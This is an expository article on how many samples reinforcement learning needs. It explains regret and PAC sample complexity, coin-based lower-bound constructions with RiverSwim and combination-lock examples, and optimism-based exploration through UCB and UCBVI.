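# How many samples reinforcement learning needs, and what optimism-based exploration costs

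## Reinforcement learning and how its use of samples is counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, and AI companies use it to refine large language models that have already learned to predict text. It takes a lot of experience, often millions or billions of interactions. Any method would need some of these interactions to solve the problem, and the rest are due to the particular method used. To separate the two, we have to be careful about what we count.

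### A small environment

RiverSwim is a toy problem from Strehl and Littman (2008). In the version in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a swimmer moves among six positions, from $s_0$ at the left end to $s_5$ at the right, in a river that flows left. The swimmer can choose LEFT or RIGHT. LEFT always works. RIGHT works with probability 0.35 (0.40 from $s_0$), and otherwise the current holds the swimmer in place or pushes it back. Choosing LEFT in $s_0$ earns a reward of 5, choosing RIGHT in $s_5$ earns 10,000, and all other choices earn nothing.

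Each position is a state, and each amount the swimmer receives is a reward. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, called the horizon $H$, after which the swimmer returns to the start. A swimmer that always chooses LEFT collects 5 per step and 1,000 per episode, so the horizon here is 200. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "always LEFT". The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average from a given state until the episode ends.

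The swimmer can collect the reward of 5 immediately but must reach $s_5$ to collect the 10,000. If it chooses its direction by a fair coin flip at every step, it gets from $s_0$ to $s_5$ in the minimum five steps about once in 5,300 attempts. Slower crossings also happen, but the current pushes the swimmer back, and it gets no reward along the way to indicate progress.

Without the water, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment. It has $S$ states and $A$ actions in each state. Each pair of state and action has a reward and a probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, add two conventions that affect how to read formulas in this field. They scale each reward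 to lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most $H$. They also let the probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner has about $S \times A \times H$ unknown distributions instead of $S \times A$.

If someone hands over all the probabilities, finding the best policy is only arithmetic. Write $V^\star_h(s)$ for the highest value any policy can reach from state $s$ with steps $h$ to $H$ still to play. The Bellman equation ties each step to the next:

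$$V^\star_h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\star_{h+1}(s')\Big\},\qquad V^\star_{H+1}(s)=0.$$

In words, the best total from a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average of the best totals from the states it may lead to. The calculation starts at the last step, after which there is no more reward, and works backwards. With one step left in $s_5$, RIGHT is worth 10,000. With two steps left in $s_4$, it is worth 0.35 times that, or 3,500. With three steps left in $s_3$, it is worth 1,225. The value falls by about two thirds with each state further left.

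A learner cannot do this sum, because it does not know the 0.35. Nor does the swimmer know about the 10,000 until it has been to $s_5$. (Chen and colleagues hide only the probabilities and reveal the rewards, and they note that hiding both changes little.)

### What makes the data different

Most machine learning uses labelled examples, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Those examples do not depend on what the program does, but in the river, the swimmer's actions determine what data it collects. A swimmer that stays near the left bank can gather a million records about $s_0$ and none about $s_5$, and more of the same behaviour will not change that. Reward also comes late, so when the swimmer receives the 10,000, it has no record of which earlier strokes led to it. Unlike a label, a reward gives the agent information only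 about the action it chose, not about what the other action would have brought.

The last of these difficulties remains even in an environment with a single state. In this setting, called the multi-armed bandit after a row of slot machines, a player chooses among $A$ arms, each of which gives a noisy reward around a mean that the player does not know. The player only has to decide which arm to pull next, since there are no other states to reach and rewards are not delayed. The average of $n$ pulls is off by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ (for noise of variance 1), so telling apart two arms whose means differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, or about a hundred for a difference of 0.1 and ten thousand for a difference of 0.01. This is the source of the inverse square that appears in nearly every sample count in the theory.

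Pulling an arm that looks worse loses reward if it really is worse, but without more pulls, the learner can't rule out that the arm is better. Optimism means choosing the action with the largest plausible value given the data so far, so uncertainty about a rarely tried action counts in its favor.

### Regret and sample complexity

There are two standard ways to score a learner. Regret is the bill for learning. If the agent plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, starting from state $s_1^k$, then over $K$ episodes

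$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^\star_1(s_1^k)-V^{\pi_k}_1(s_1^k)\Big).$$

Each term is how much less reward the agent gets in that episode than the best policy would. An agent that never improves loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to $K$. The regret of an agent that learns grows more slowly.

Sample complexity ignores the bill and asks when the result is good enough. It is the number of episodes $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ after which the learner can hand over a policy $\hat\pi$ with

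$$\Pr\Big(V^\star_1-V^{\hat\pi}_1\le\varepsilon\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Theorists call this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and $\varepsilon$ to "approximately". Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues for using this measure when mistakes have serious consequences, and gives the example of a clinical trial that cannot assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. But the example also supports using regret, which counts the poor treatment patients receive during learning, whereas a guarantee about the final policy does not.

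A bound on regret implies a bound on sample complexity. Suppose a learner's expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{CK}$, where $C$ depends on the size of the environment.

1. Divide by $K$. The average loss per episode is at most $\sqrt{CK}/K=\sqrt{C/K}$.
2. Pick one of the $K$ policies at random and keep it. Its expected loss is exactly that average.
3. Ask for an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Then $\sqrt{C/K}\le\varepsilon$, which means $K\ge C/\varepsilon^2$.

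Halving the tolerated error therefore quadruples the number of episodes. The definition requires a bound that holds with high probability, but step 3 gives only an expectation. Markov's inequality turns the second into the first, since under it a quantity that is never negative exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. This step multiplies the number of episodes by $1/\delta^2$. Chen and colleagues let $\delta$ shrink only as one over the logarithm of $SAH$, so this factor grows only as the square of that logarithm. For a learner with $C$ of order $SAH^3$, they get about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Up to logarithms, no learner can guarantee fewer for every environment of that size.

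For RiverSwim with $S=6$, $A=2$, $H=200$ and $\varepsilon=2$ (one percent of the largest conceivable total, with rewards on the 0-to-1 scale), this formula gives 24 million episodes, or 4.8 billion steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Yet in *The many faces of optimism* (2008), five exploration algorithms each collected between 3.0 and 3.2 million in reward in 5,000 steps on a six-state RiverSwim, compared with the 25,000 that always choosing LEFT would have brought.

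The formula and the experiment don't contradict each other. The formula covers the worst case among all environments with six states and two actions, including those whose probabilities change at each of the 200 steps, and it provides a certificate of accuracy. The experiment used one fixed, fairly easy river environment and recorded only the total reward. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a worst-case bound as a forecast.

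"Sample complexity" has a second meaning that causes real confusion. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, let the learner run forever and count the episodes in which its policy is more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best:

$$N_\varepsilon=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbf 1\{\Delta_k>\varepsilon\},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the loss in episode $k$. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, use the same count with steps in place of episodes, and they warn that low regret does not imply low sample complexity, or the reverse. That seems to clash with the derivation above.

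A bound on regret can be converted into a guarantee of one good policy after $K$ episodes, but it does not limit the number of mistakes, which also depends on every later episode. Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can have both a finite bound on its mistakes and expected regret that grows slower than the number of episodes on every two-armed bandit. An arm may look bad through bad luck, and a learner that abandons it after a bounded number of pulls will lose reward at a constant rate forever in some other bandit where that arm is best. To avoid this, the learner has to keep returning to the arm, and each return is a mistake in the original bandit. A finite bound on mistakes does not ensure low regret either. An algorithm that stops learning once it is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal makes no more mistakes, but it can lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every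 later episode, so its regret keeps growing linearly.

Dann and colleagues' remedy is to bound the mistakes for all values of $\varepsilon$ at once, with high probability. Such a bound does imply a high-probability bound on regret.

### Where the data come from

The same environment can cost very different amounts to learn, depending on how the learner gets at it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

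With simulator access (papers call this "a generative model"), the learner may choose any state and action and receive an independent draw of the next state. In the river example, it can put the swimmer straight into $s_5$. There are only twelve state-action pairs, so 12,000 calls, a thousand for each pair, would estimate the 0.35 probability to within about 1.5 percentage points. This removes the problem of exploration and leaves only estimation. A video game that can only restart from its opening screen does not give simulator access, even though it is a simulator in the everyday sense.

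In online interaction, the learner starts in a state chosen by the environment and can collect data on other states only by reaching them through its own actions. It does not know in advance which states it can reach, or how. Its samples also depend on its earlier choices, so the simplest statistical tools do not apply. Optimism is used in this setting because only here does the learner have to decide where to explore while the steps it spends exploring count against it.

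Offline learning uses a fixed dataset recorded by some other policy and allows no further interaction. Its success therefore depends on how well the data cover the states a good policy would visit. If the records come from a swimmer that always chose LEFT, they contain nothing about $s_5$, no matter how many there are. Steier measures this coverage with a coefficient. When the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour without further assumptions.

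We can infer little about the sample count in one of these settings from the count in another. A count of simulator calls leaves out the steps a learner would need to reach each state, and an offline count applies only if whoever collected the data already reached the relevant states.

### Episodes, steps and tokens

The last source of confusion is the unit in which samples are counted. An episode contains $H$ steps, so $K$ episodes make $KH$ steps, and papers use $T$ for either number. Dann and colleagues use it for the number of episodes, while Chen and colleagues, in their treatment of MDPs, use it for the number of steps, $T=KH$. A regret of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ equals $\sqrt{SAH^2T}$ when $T$ counts steps, but a reader who takes $T$ for episodes will think the second version is better by a factor of $\sqrt H$, which is about 14 in the river example.

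Ma and Lee study a process that has no episodes and never restarts. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, with $\gamma$ just below 1, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon. For small $\varepsilon$, their algorithm acts within $\varepsilon$ of the best on all but about $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ steps. With $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, this is the same expression as the $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ above, but it is a number of steps (and of mistakes, in the second sense of sample complexity) rather than episodes. Since an episode has $H$ steps, the bound is smaller by a factor of $H$ when both are measured in steps. Much of this difference arises because the probabilities in Ma and Lee's setting stay the same at every step, so there are fewer of them to learn.

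Experiments on the same test problem can differ in the number of states and the length of an episode. The RiverSwim experiment in *Provable and Practical* (2023) has twelve states and a horizon of 40, so a thousand episodes amount to 40,000 steps, whereas with a horizon of 200 they would amount to 200,000.

For language models, samples can also be counted in a third unit, the token, which is a word or part of a word. A model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token counts as an action, an answer of 2,000 tokens is an episode of 2,000 steps. If the whole answer counts as a single action, the episode has one step, and for any given question the problem is a bandit with an astronomical number of arms. A million such answers are a million episodes and two billion tokens. If each answer receives a single reward at the end, the model receives a million rewards under either way of counting,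 but most of the computing cost depends on the number of tokens.

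## Lower bounds: how many episodes any learner needs

In the worst case, any learner, however it explores, needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The proof reduces learning in an MDP to deciding whether a coin is fair.

### A slightly biased coin

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability $1/2$ and another with probability $1/2+\beta$. In $n$ tosses, the fair coin gives $n/2$ heads on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$, and the biased coin averages $n\beta$ more. With $\beta=0.05$ and 100 tosses, the averages are 50 and 55 and the standard deviation is about 5, so the coins are hard to tell apart. With 400 tosses, the averages are 200 and 220 and the standard deviation is about 10, so someone who calls the coin biased whenever it shows more than 210 heads will still be wrong about one time in six. The number of tosses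 needed to tell the coins apart grows as $1/\beta^2$, the inverse square of the difference, as it does for two arms of a bandit.

A cleverer way of reading the results would not change this, because each toss carries only so much information. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two coins give to the outcome:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12+\beta\big)=-\tfrac12\log(1-4\beta^2)\ \le\ 4\beta^2\qquad(\beta\le\tfrac14).$$

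The information from separate tosses adds up. To miss a biased coin with probability at most $\delta$, without calling every coin biased, a tester needs about $\log(1/\delta)$ of information in total, which takes at least about $\log(1/\delta)/(4\beta^2)$ tosses. The number of tosses grows more slowly with confidence than with precision. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies it by 2.3, while detecting a bias half as large multiplies it by four.

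If there are many coins and at most one is biased, the tester has to toss each one about $1/\beta^2$ times, because tossing one coin gives no information about the others.

### An environment made of coins

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) turns this row of coins into an MDP. The smallest version has four states. The agent starts in a waiting state and can stay or leave at each step until a deadline about a third of the way through the episode. When it leaves, it moves to a junction, where it picks one of $A$ actions. In effect, a coin toss then sends it to a good state on heads or a bad state on tails, and it stays there until the episode ends. The bad state gives no reward. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from a fixed step after the deadline, so leaving early brings no extra reward.

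All of these coins are fair except the one for a particular action at a particular step, which gives a $1/2+\beta$ chance of reaching the good state. To do better than a fair coin, the agent has to leave the waiting state at the right moment and then take that action.

To use more states, Domingues and colleagues put a tree between the waiting state and the coin toss. Each action in the tree leads with certainty to one branch. The agent ends up at one of $L$ leaves, where its next action tosses the coin. Since every branching point has at least two branches, the leaves make up at least a quarter of all states. The coin is now biased for only one combination of step, leaf and action. If the deadline allows $m$ different departure times, there are $n=mLA$ combinations, which is of order $HSA$.

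Let $W$ be the number of steps on which the good state gives reward. An ordinary combination yields $W/2$ on average and the special one $W(1/2+\beta)$, so finding the special one gains $\beta W$. Because $W$ is of the same order as $H$, a gap of $\varepsilon$ in value corresponds to a gap of only about $\varepsilon/H$ in probability. Long horizons require more episodes because one transition decides the reward for most of the episode, so a difference in its probability can matter even when it is very hard to detect.

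Each episode contains exactly one toss. Multiplying gives the bound:

$$\underbrace{HSA}_{\text{combinations}}\times\underbrace{(H/\varepsilon)^2}_{\text{tosses for each}}=\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

### Why clever choices do not help

This multiplication assumes that the learner has to test every combination. To show that even a good learner can't skip most of them, Domingues and colleagues consider how the learner behaves in a reference environment where all $n$ coins are fair.

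1. Set $\beta=2\varepsilon/W$, so that a special combination would be worth $2\varepsilon$ more than the rest. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best must then choose that combination with probability above one half.
2. No policy can choose two different combinations with probability above one half each. In the reference environment, the learner's final policy therefore passes over all combinations but one, at least.
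3. If some combination $c$ were special, the learner would have to end up favouring it, with probability at least $1-\delta$. But its data would differ from the reference data only in the tosses made at $c$, and each of those carries at most $4\beta^2=16\varepsilon^2/W^2$ of information. So even in the reference environment, it must toss the coin at $c$ often enough to collect about $\log(1/\delta)$.
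4. Add up the tosses over all combinations. With one toss per episode, the sum is the number of episodes.

The result is

$$\mathbb E[\text{episodes}]\ \ge\ \frac{n\,W^2}{32\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{3456}\cdot\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta .$$

The second inequality comes from $m=H/3$, $L\ge S/4$ and $W\ge H/3$. It holds for $\varepsilon\le H/24$ and $\delta\le1/16$, provided the horizon is at least three times the depth of the tree.

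The argument does not depend on how the learner picks its next action, so it covers optimism, random exploration and any other strategy. In the reference environment every policy is equally good, so a learner that stopped after one episode would be right whichever policy it chose. It still needs the full number of episodes, because with fewer it could not tell this environment from one with a biased coin.

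Domingues and colleagues prove the same bound, with half the constant, for the kind of sample complexity that counts mistakes. That version applies to algorithms that play a deterministic policy in each episode.

### Where the three factors of the horizon come from

Two of the three factors of $H$ come from the size of the prize, through $(H/\varepsilon)^2$. The third comes from the number of steps at which the special action might work. In the construction, the environment may behave differently at every step, so there are $H$ times as many things to learn. Steier attributes one of the factors to a union bound over the steps, which is the allowance a proof makes for many estimates that could each go wrong, but a union bound normally adds only a logarithmic factor.

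The stationary case, where the probabilities must be the same at every step, confirms this. The waiting state no longer serves a purpose, so Domingues and colleagues remove it. The special coin is then identified by only a leaf and an action, and the bound drops to order $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The lower bound has a single factor of $S$ because the learner can choose well without a complete model, not because the proof is weak. A complete model has a probability for every state-action pair and possible next state, which is about $S^2A$ numbers, or $S^2AH$ if they change with the step. Jamieson explains in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, that the learner only has to know the average value of the states that an action leads to. That is one number per state-action pair, and the learner can estimate it accurately even while many of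 the individual probabilities remain rough.

### The same bound for regret

The same coins limit how much reward a learner can collect on the way. Suppose it plays $K$ episodes. Spread over about $HSA$ combinations, that makes $K/(HSA)$ tosses of each coin, too few to reveal a bias much smaller than $\sqrt{HSA/K}$. In an environment with a bias of about this size, the learner misses the special combination in a large share of its episodes and loses about $H\sqrt{HSA/K}$ each time. Over $K$ episodes this comes to

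$$K\cdot H\sqrt{\frac{HSA}{K}}=\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

Domingues and colleagues prove this with a constant of $1/(48\sqrt6)$, about 1/118, for $K\ge HSA$. Jin and colleagues had stated the bound in 2018 with only a sketch of a proof. Chen and colleagues give a version for every $K$, in which the regret is at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{H^3SAK},\ HK\big\}.$$

For fewer than $SAH$ episodes, the second term is smaller. So in the hardest environments, a learner loses a fixed share of the largest possible reward in every episode until it has played roughly $SAH$ episodes. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) presents the first algorithm that matches the $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ rate for large $K$ without extra logarithms, so the rate is no longer in doubt.

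The bias in this argument shrinks as $K$ grows, so the proof uses a different environment for each number of episodes. It does not show that regret grows like $\sqrt K$ indefinitely in any single environment.

### A worked example

Suppose an environment has $S=100$ states, $A=10$ actions and a horizon of $H=50$. We want a policy within 5% of the largest possible total of 50, so $\varepsilon=2.5$.

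There are $50\times100\times10=50{,}000$ combinations of step, state and action. A value gap of 2.5 out of 50 is a probability gap of 0.05, and detecting that bias in a coin took about 400 tosses. Multiplying 50,000 by 400 gives 20 million episodes, or a billion steps at 50 steps each. That would take almost twelve days in a simulated environment that runs a thousand steps per second, and about three years on a robot that takes ten actions per second.

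If we write the tolerated error as a fraction $\eta$ of the maximum, so that $\varepsilon=\eta H$, the formula becomes $HSA/\eta^2$. For a fixed $\eta$, the number of episodes grows in proportion to the horizon $H$, and the number of steps in proportion to $H^2$. Reducing the tolerated error from 5% to 1% would raise the 20 million to 500 million.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and here that matters a lot. The proved constant is 1/3456, and the condition $\varepsilon\le H/24$ allows errors only up to 2.08, which just excludes the example. With $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem guarantees that some environment requires about 27,000 episodes. (A hundred states do not fill the tree exactly, which costs up to another factor of about two.)

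Much of the gap comes from rounding that makes the theorem hold for all sizes. We can put the example's numbers into the first inequality, $nW^2\log(1/\delta)/32\varepsilon^2$, with 114 states instead of 100 so that the tree is full. The tree then has 100 leaves, and with 16 departure times the good state gives reward on 31 steps. For $\varepsilon=2.5$ this gives about 230,000 episodes, or 11.5 million steps.

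The proof establishes a floor of a few hundred thousand episodes in an environment of this size. The formula that gives 20 million is reliable for predicting how the requirement scales, for example when the horizon doubles, but much less reliable for estimating the number of episodes needed.

If the environment's probabilities are the same at every step, the $H^2$ version applies, and the same calculation gives 400,000 episodes instead of 20 million. A learner that knows in advance that the probabilities stay the same saves this factor of 50.

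### What a simulator would save

Much of this sample requirement seems to arise because an online learner has to reach states by acting, whereas a simulator lets it sample any state directly. A fair comparison of the two settings counts transitions, because a simulator call produces one transition and an episode produces $H$.

Chen and colleagues analyse the plainest way to use a simulator. The learner draws the same number of samples for every combination of state, action and step, estimates the probabilities, and computes the best policy for those estimates. It needs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per combination, and there are $SAH$ combinations, so the total is of order $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$. The online bound of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, at $H$ transitions each, comes to exactly the same. (Jamieson's slides have $H^3$ in the simulator total, which is the right order only if the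 probabilities do not change from step to step.)

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimistic algorithm reaches the online bound, up to logarithmic factors, for every $K$. They also point out that no method can improve on this order even with a simulator. In the example, that means a billion simulator calls, or 20,000 for each of the 50,000 combinations.

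To get this result, Chen and colleagues build a second hard environment, in which the difficulty is spread over all the steps. The environment with the waiting state does not explain the result, because it has only one informative transition per episode, and a simulator could save a factor of $H$ by skipping the other 49. The second environment consists of pairs of states, and each episode starts in a pair chosen at random. One state of the pair gives a reward of 1 per step. The other gives no reward, and the agent cannot leave it. At every step the agent has a chance of about $1/H$ of moving from the first state to the second. One action, possibly a different one at each step, lowers this chance by about $\varepsilon/H^2$.

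With a horizon of 50 and $\varepsilon=2.5$, the learner has to tell a 2.0% risk of falling from a 1.9% risk. The variance of a single trial is about $1/H$, so this takes about

$$\frac{1/H}{(\varepsilon/H^2)^2}=\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}=20{,}000$$

trials, for each action at each step in each pair. An agent that starts in the paying state often stays there for most of the episode, and nearly every step it spends there is a useful trial. A simulator has almost nothing to skip.

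This also explains how an online learner can do as well as one with a simulator, even though some states are hard to reach. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a thousand episodes on average, a mistake there lowers the average return by at most a thousandth of $H$. The learner can know little about such a state and still have a policy that does well from the start of an episode. The simulator method of Chen and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee, since its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state and at every step.

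In the worst case, then, a learner needs most of its episodes to overcome statistical noise, and even a perfect exploration rule would not require far fewer than a good one. A bad rule can still require far more episodes, and the lower bound does not justify using one. For the swimmer who chose directions by coin flips, each further position makes a direct crossing several times rarer.

### Older bounds for discounted rewards

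The result grew out of work on processes that never restart, where a discount factor $\gamma$ replaces the horizon. In 2009 Strehl, Li and Littman proved a lower bound of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on how far ahead the agent has to look. Lattimore and Hutter added the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ in 2012. Around the same time Azar, Munos and Kappen proved a bound of that order for learners with a simulator, and Chen and colleagues note that it also applies to online learners. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has since proved an upper bound of $SA\log(SA/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, which matches the simulator bound up to a constant.

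In 2015, Dann and Brunskill proved a lower bound of order $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ on the number of episodes. Their hard environments used the same probabilities at every step, and their proof covered only learners that output a deterministic policy. Domingues and colleagues removed both restrictions.

### What the worst case leaves open

The theorem shows that every learner that meets the guarantee in all environments of a given size needs this many episodes in at least one of them. The environment someone actually has may need fewer. The bound also doesn't apply to a learner that gives up the guarantee. For example, a learner that always picks the first leaf, the first action and the first moment needs no data in the environment where those choices are right, but it fails in all the others.

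The hard environment is also unusual. Its combinations are unrelated, so a learner that has found 49,999 of them to be fair coins still knows nothing about the last one. The agent gets no partial reward for coming close, and the right action at step 12 may be useless at step 13. In most environments that people care about, what an agent learns in one situation helps in others. A robot that learns how a joint responds at one moment has also learned something about how it will respond at the next, and often about similar positions.

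The RiverSwim figure of 24 million episodes is too high partly because the river's current does not change during an episode. The $H^2$ version of the bound therefore applies, and it gives 120,000 episodes, or 24 million steps. That is still far more than the experiment's 5,000 steps, partly because the rewards at the two banks differ so much that a learner can choose between them without estimating anything to within a tenth of a percentage point.

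Zhang and colleagues likewise remark that reinforcement learning algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest, and they prove smaller regret bounds for several kinds of environments, including nearly deterministic ones. Two algorithms can both attain the minimax bound even if one needs a thousand times as many episodes as the other in such an environment.

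## How optimism works and what it guarantees

The number of episodes a learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$ if it explores at random, but grows only polynomially in $S$, $A$ and $H$ if it uses optimism.

### A lock that random play cannot open

The usual example is a combination lock. The one in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has two actions, $H$ steps per episode and $H+2$ states. At each step, the right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one ruins the attempt. The agent gets a reward only if all $H$ actions are right, and a failed attempt looks the same whether the mistake came at step 2 or at step 49.

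With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, a random sequence opens the lock about once in $A^H$ episodes. For two actions and 50 steps, that is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, episodes. A simulator running a thousand steps per second would take 1.8 million years to complete them.

A common rule in practice, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. It works tolerably in a bandit, where its regret over $T$ pulls grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the best methods. It fails in the lock because no action looks better than any other until the first success.

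*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why, using the example of a lock, which it traces back to Koenig and Simmons. Q-learning stores an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If all estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent receives a nonzero reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that an agent that breaks ties at random therefore acts uniformly at random until it happens to open the lock, no matter what share of its actions it reserves for exploration.

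An optimistic learner assumes that any action it has not tried may lead to the reward. Suppose it knows that the lock is deterministic, so a single try reveals where an action leads. At each of the 50 steps, the agent is either on the right path or in the dead end, with two actions available in each case, so there are at most 200 actions to try. In every episode, the learner plays the sequence that would earn the most reward if all untried actions turned out well. It already knows the outcome of any sequence without an untried action, so it would choose such a sequence only if it opened the lock. Every failed episode therefore includes at least one untried action, and the lock opens after at most 200 failures.

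A learner that doesn't know the lock is deterministic has to repeat its tries. For 52 states and an error of half the reward, the worst-case formula $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives 52 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is a lot for such a simple lock, but 20 million times fewer than random play needs.

### Upper confidence bounds

When outcomes are noisy, the learner needs a rule for how high a value is still plausible. Lai and Robbins introduced the idea for bandits in 1985. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version for rewards between 0 and 1. In round $t$, the learner pulls the arm with the highest score

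$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The score is an upper confidence bound, a value that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed. The square root is the exploration bonus.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the left arm has averaged 0.60 over 900 pulls and the right arm 0.40 over 100 pulls. Since $2\ln 1000$ is 13.8, the left arm scores $0.60+0.12=0.72$ and the right arm $0.40+0.37=0.77$. The learner pulls the right arm, even though its average is lower. If that average stays at 0.40, about 30 more pulls bring its score below the left arm's, and the learner switches back.

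As long as each arm's average is off by no more than its bonus, the best arm's score is at least its true mean, and a worse arm's score is at most its true mean plus twice its bonus. The learner therefore stops pulling the worse arm once twice its bonus is smaller than the gap $\Delta$ between the two means, which takes about $8\ln t/\Delta^2$ pulls. For a gap of 0.2, that is about 1,840 pulls by round 10,000 and 2,760 by round one million, so the number of pulls grows by only half when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

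Each of those pulls loses $\Delta$, so a bad arm adds at most about $8\ln t/\Delta$ to the regret. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) used this argument to prove that, with $A$ arms and a smallest gap of $\Delta$, the regret after any number of rounds $t$ is at most $(8A/\Delta)\ln t+5A$.

This bound becomes useless when $\Delta$ is tiny, even though confusing two nearly equal arms does little harm. Chen and colleagues therefore set a threshold for the gap. Pulling arms with gaps below the threshold adds at most the threshold to the regret in each of $T$ rounds, and the formula above bounds the regret from the other arms. With the best choice of threshold, the total regret is of order $\sqrt{AT\log T}$ whatever the gaps are.

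### From arms to whole environments

In an environment with many states, the learner has to be optimistic about where its actions lead. Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm classes a state as "known" once the learner has tried its actions often enough, and plans either to collect reward among the known states or to reach an unknown one. R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses a single plan for both purposes. It treats every insufficiently tried action as earning the maximum reward from then on, so the learner seeks out those actions unless the known states offer more. Instead of dividing states into known and unknown, UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) keeps a range of plausible probabilities for where each action leads, and narrows it as data come in. The learner then follows the best policy for the most favourable environment within those ranges.

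UCRL2's regret guarantee was still well above the lower bound. For environments whose probabilities stay the same at every step, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives the guarantee as $HS\sqrt{AT}$ over $T$ steps and the lower bound as $\sqrt{HSAT}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{HS}$, or about 70 for 100 states and a horizon of 50. Because accuracy improves with the square root of the data, this corresponds to 5,000 times as many episodes.

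Azar and colleagues closed most of this gap with an algorithm called UCBVI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". It plans with the estimated probabilities and adds a bonus to the value of each action, instead of searching for a favourable environment. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for every algorithm of the UCRL2 kind, some choice of bonuses gives the same result. The matching bonus is how much the average value of the next state would rise if we replaced the estimated probabilities with the most favourable plausible ones.

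### UCBVI line by line

The version below keeps separate counts for each step $h$ of the episode, as Chen and colleagues do.

1. Before the first episode, set all counts to zero and every value estimate to $H$, the largest possible total.
2. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency, $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)=N_h(s,a,s')/N_h(s,a)$. Here $N_h(s,a)$ counts how often the learner took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $N_h(s,a,s')$ counts how often this led to $s'$.
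3. Compute a bonus $b_h(s,a)$ for every action. The simplest choice is of order $H/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$, times a logarithm.
4. Plan backwards from the last step to the first:
$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\ r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')+b_h(s,a)\Big\},\qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a).$$
5. Play one episode, always taking the action with the highest $Q_h(s,a)$.
6. Add the observed transitions to the counts and return to line 2.

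Line 4 is the Bellman equation with estimated probabilities in place of the true ones and an added bonus. The cap at $H$ rules out estimates above $H$, which no policy could reach. Line 5 involves no randomness, so all exploration comes from the bonuses.

Planning backwards also carries a bonus from an unfamiliar state to the familiar states that lead to it. In RiverSwim, a swimmer that has rarely been to $s_5$ gives the actions there a high value. This raises the value of swimming right in $s_4$, then in $s_3$, and so on back to the left bank. The swimmer will then set out on the long trip against the current to explore $s_5$. A bandit rule run separately in each state could not do this, because in $s_0$ it would use only the rewards received there, and swimming right has never produced one.

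Computation is a smaller burden than data collection. Each episode takes about as much computation as solving an environment with known probabilities, and Azar and colleagues note that the learner can recompute its plan less often without changing the order of the regret.

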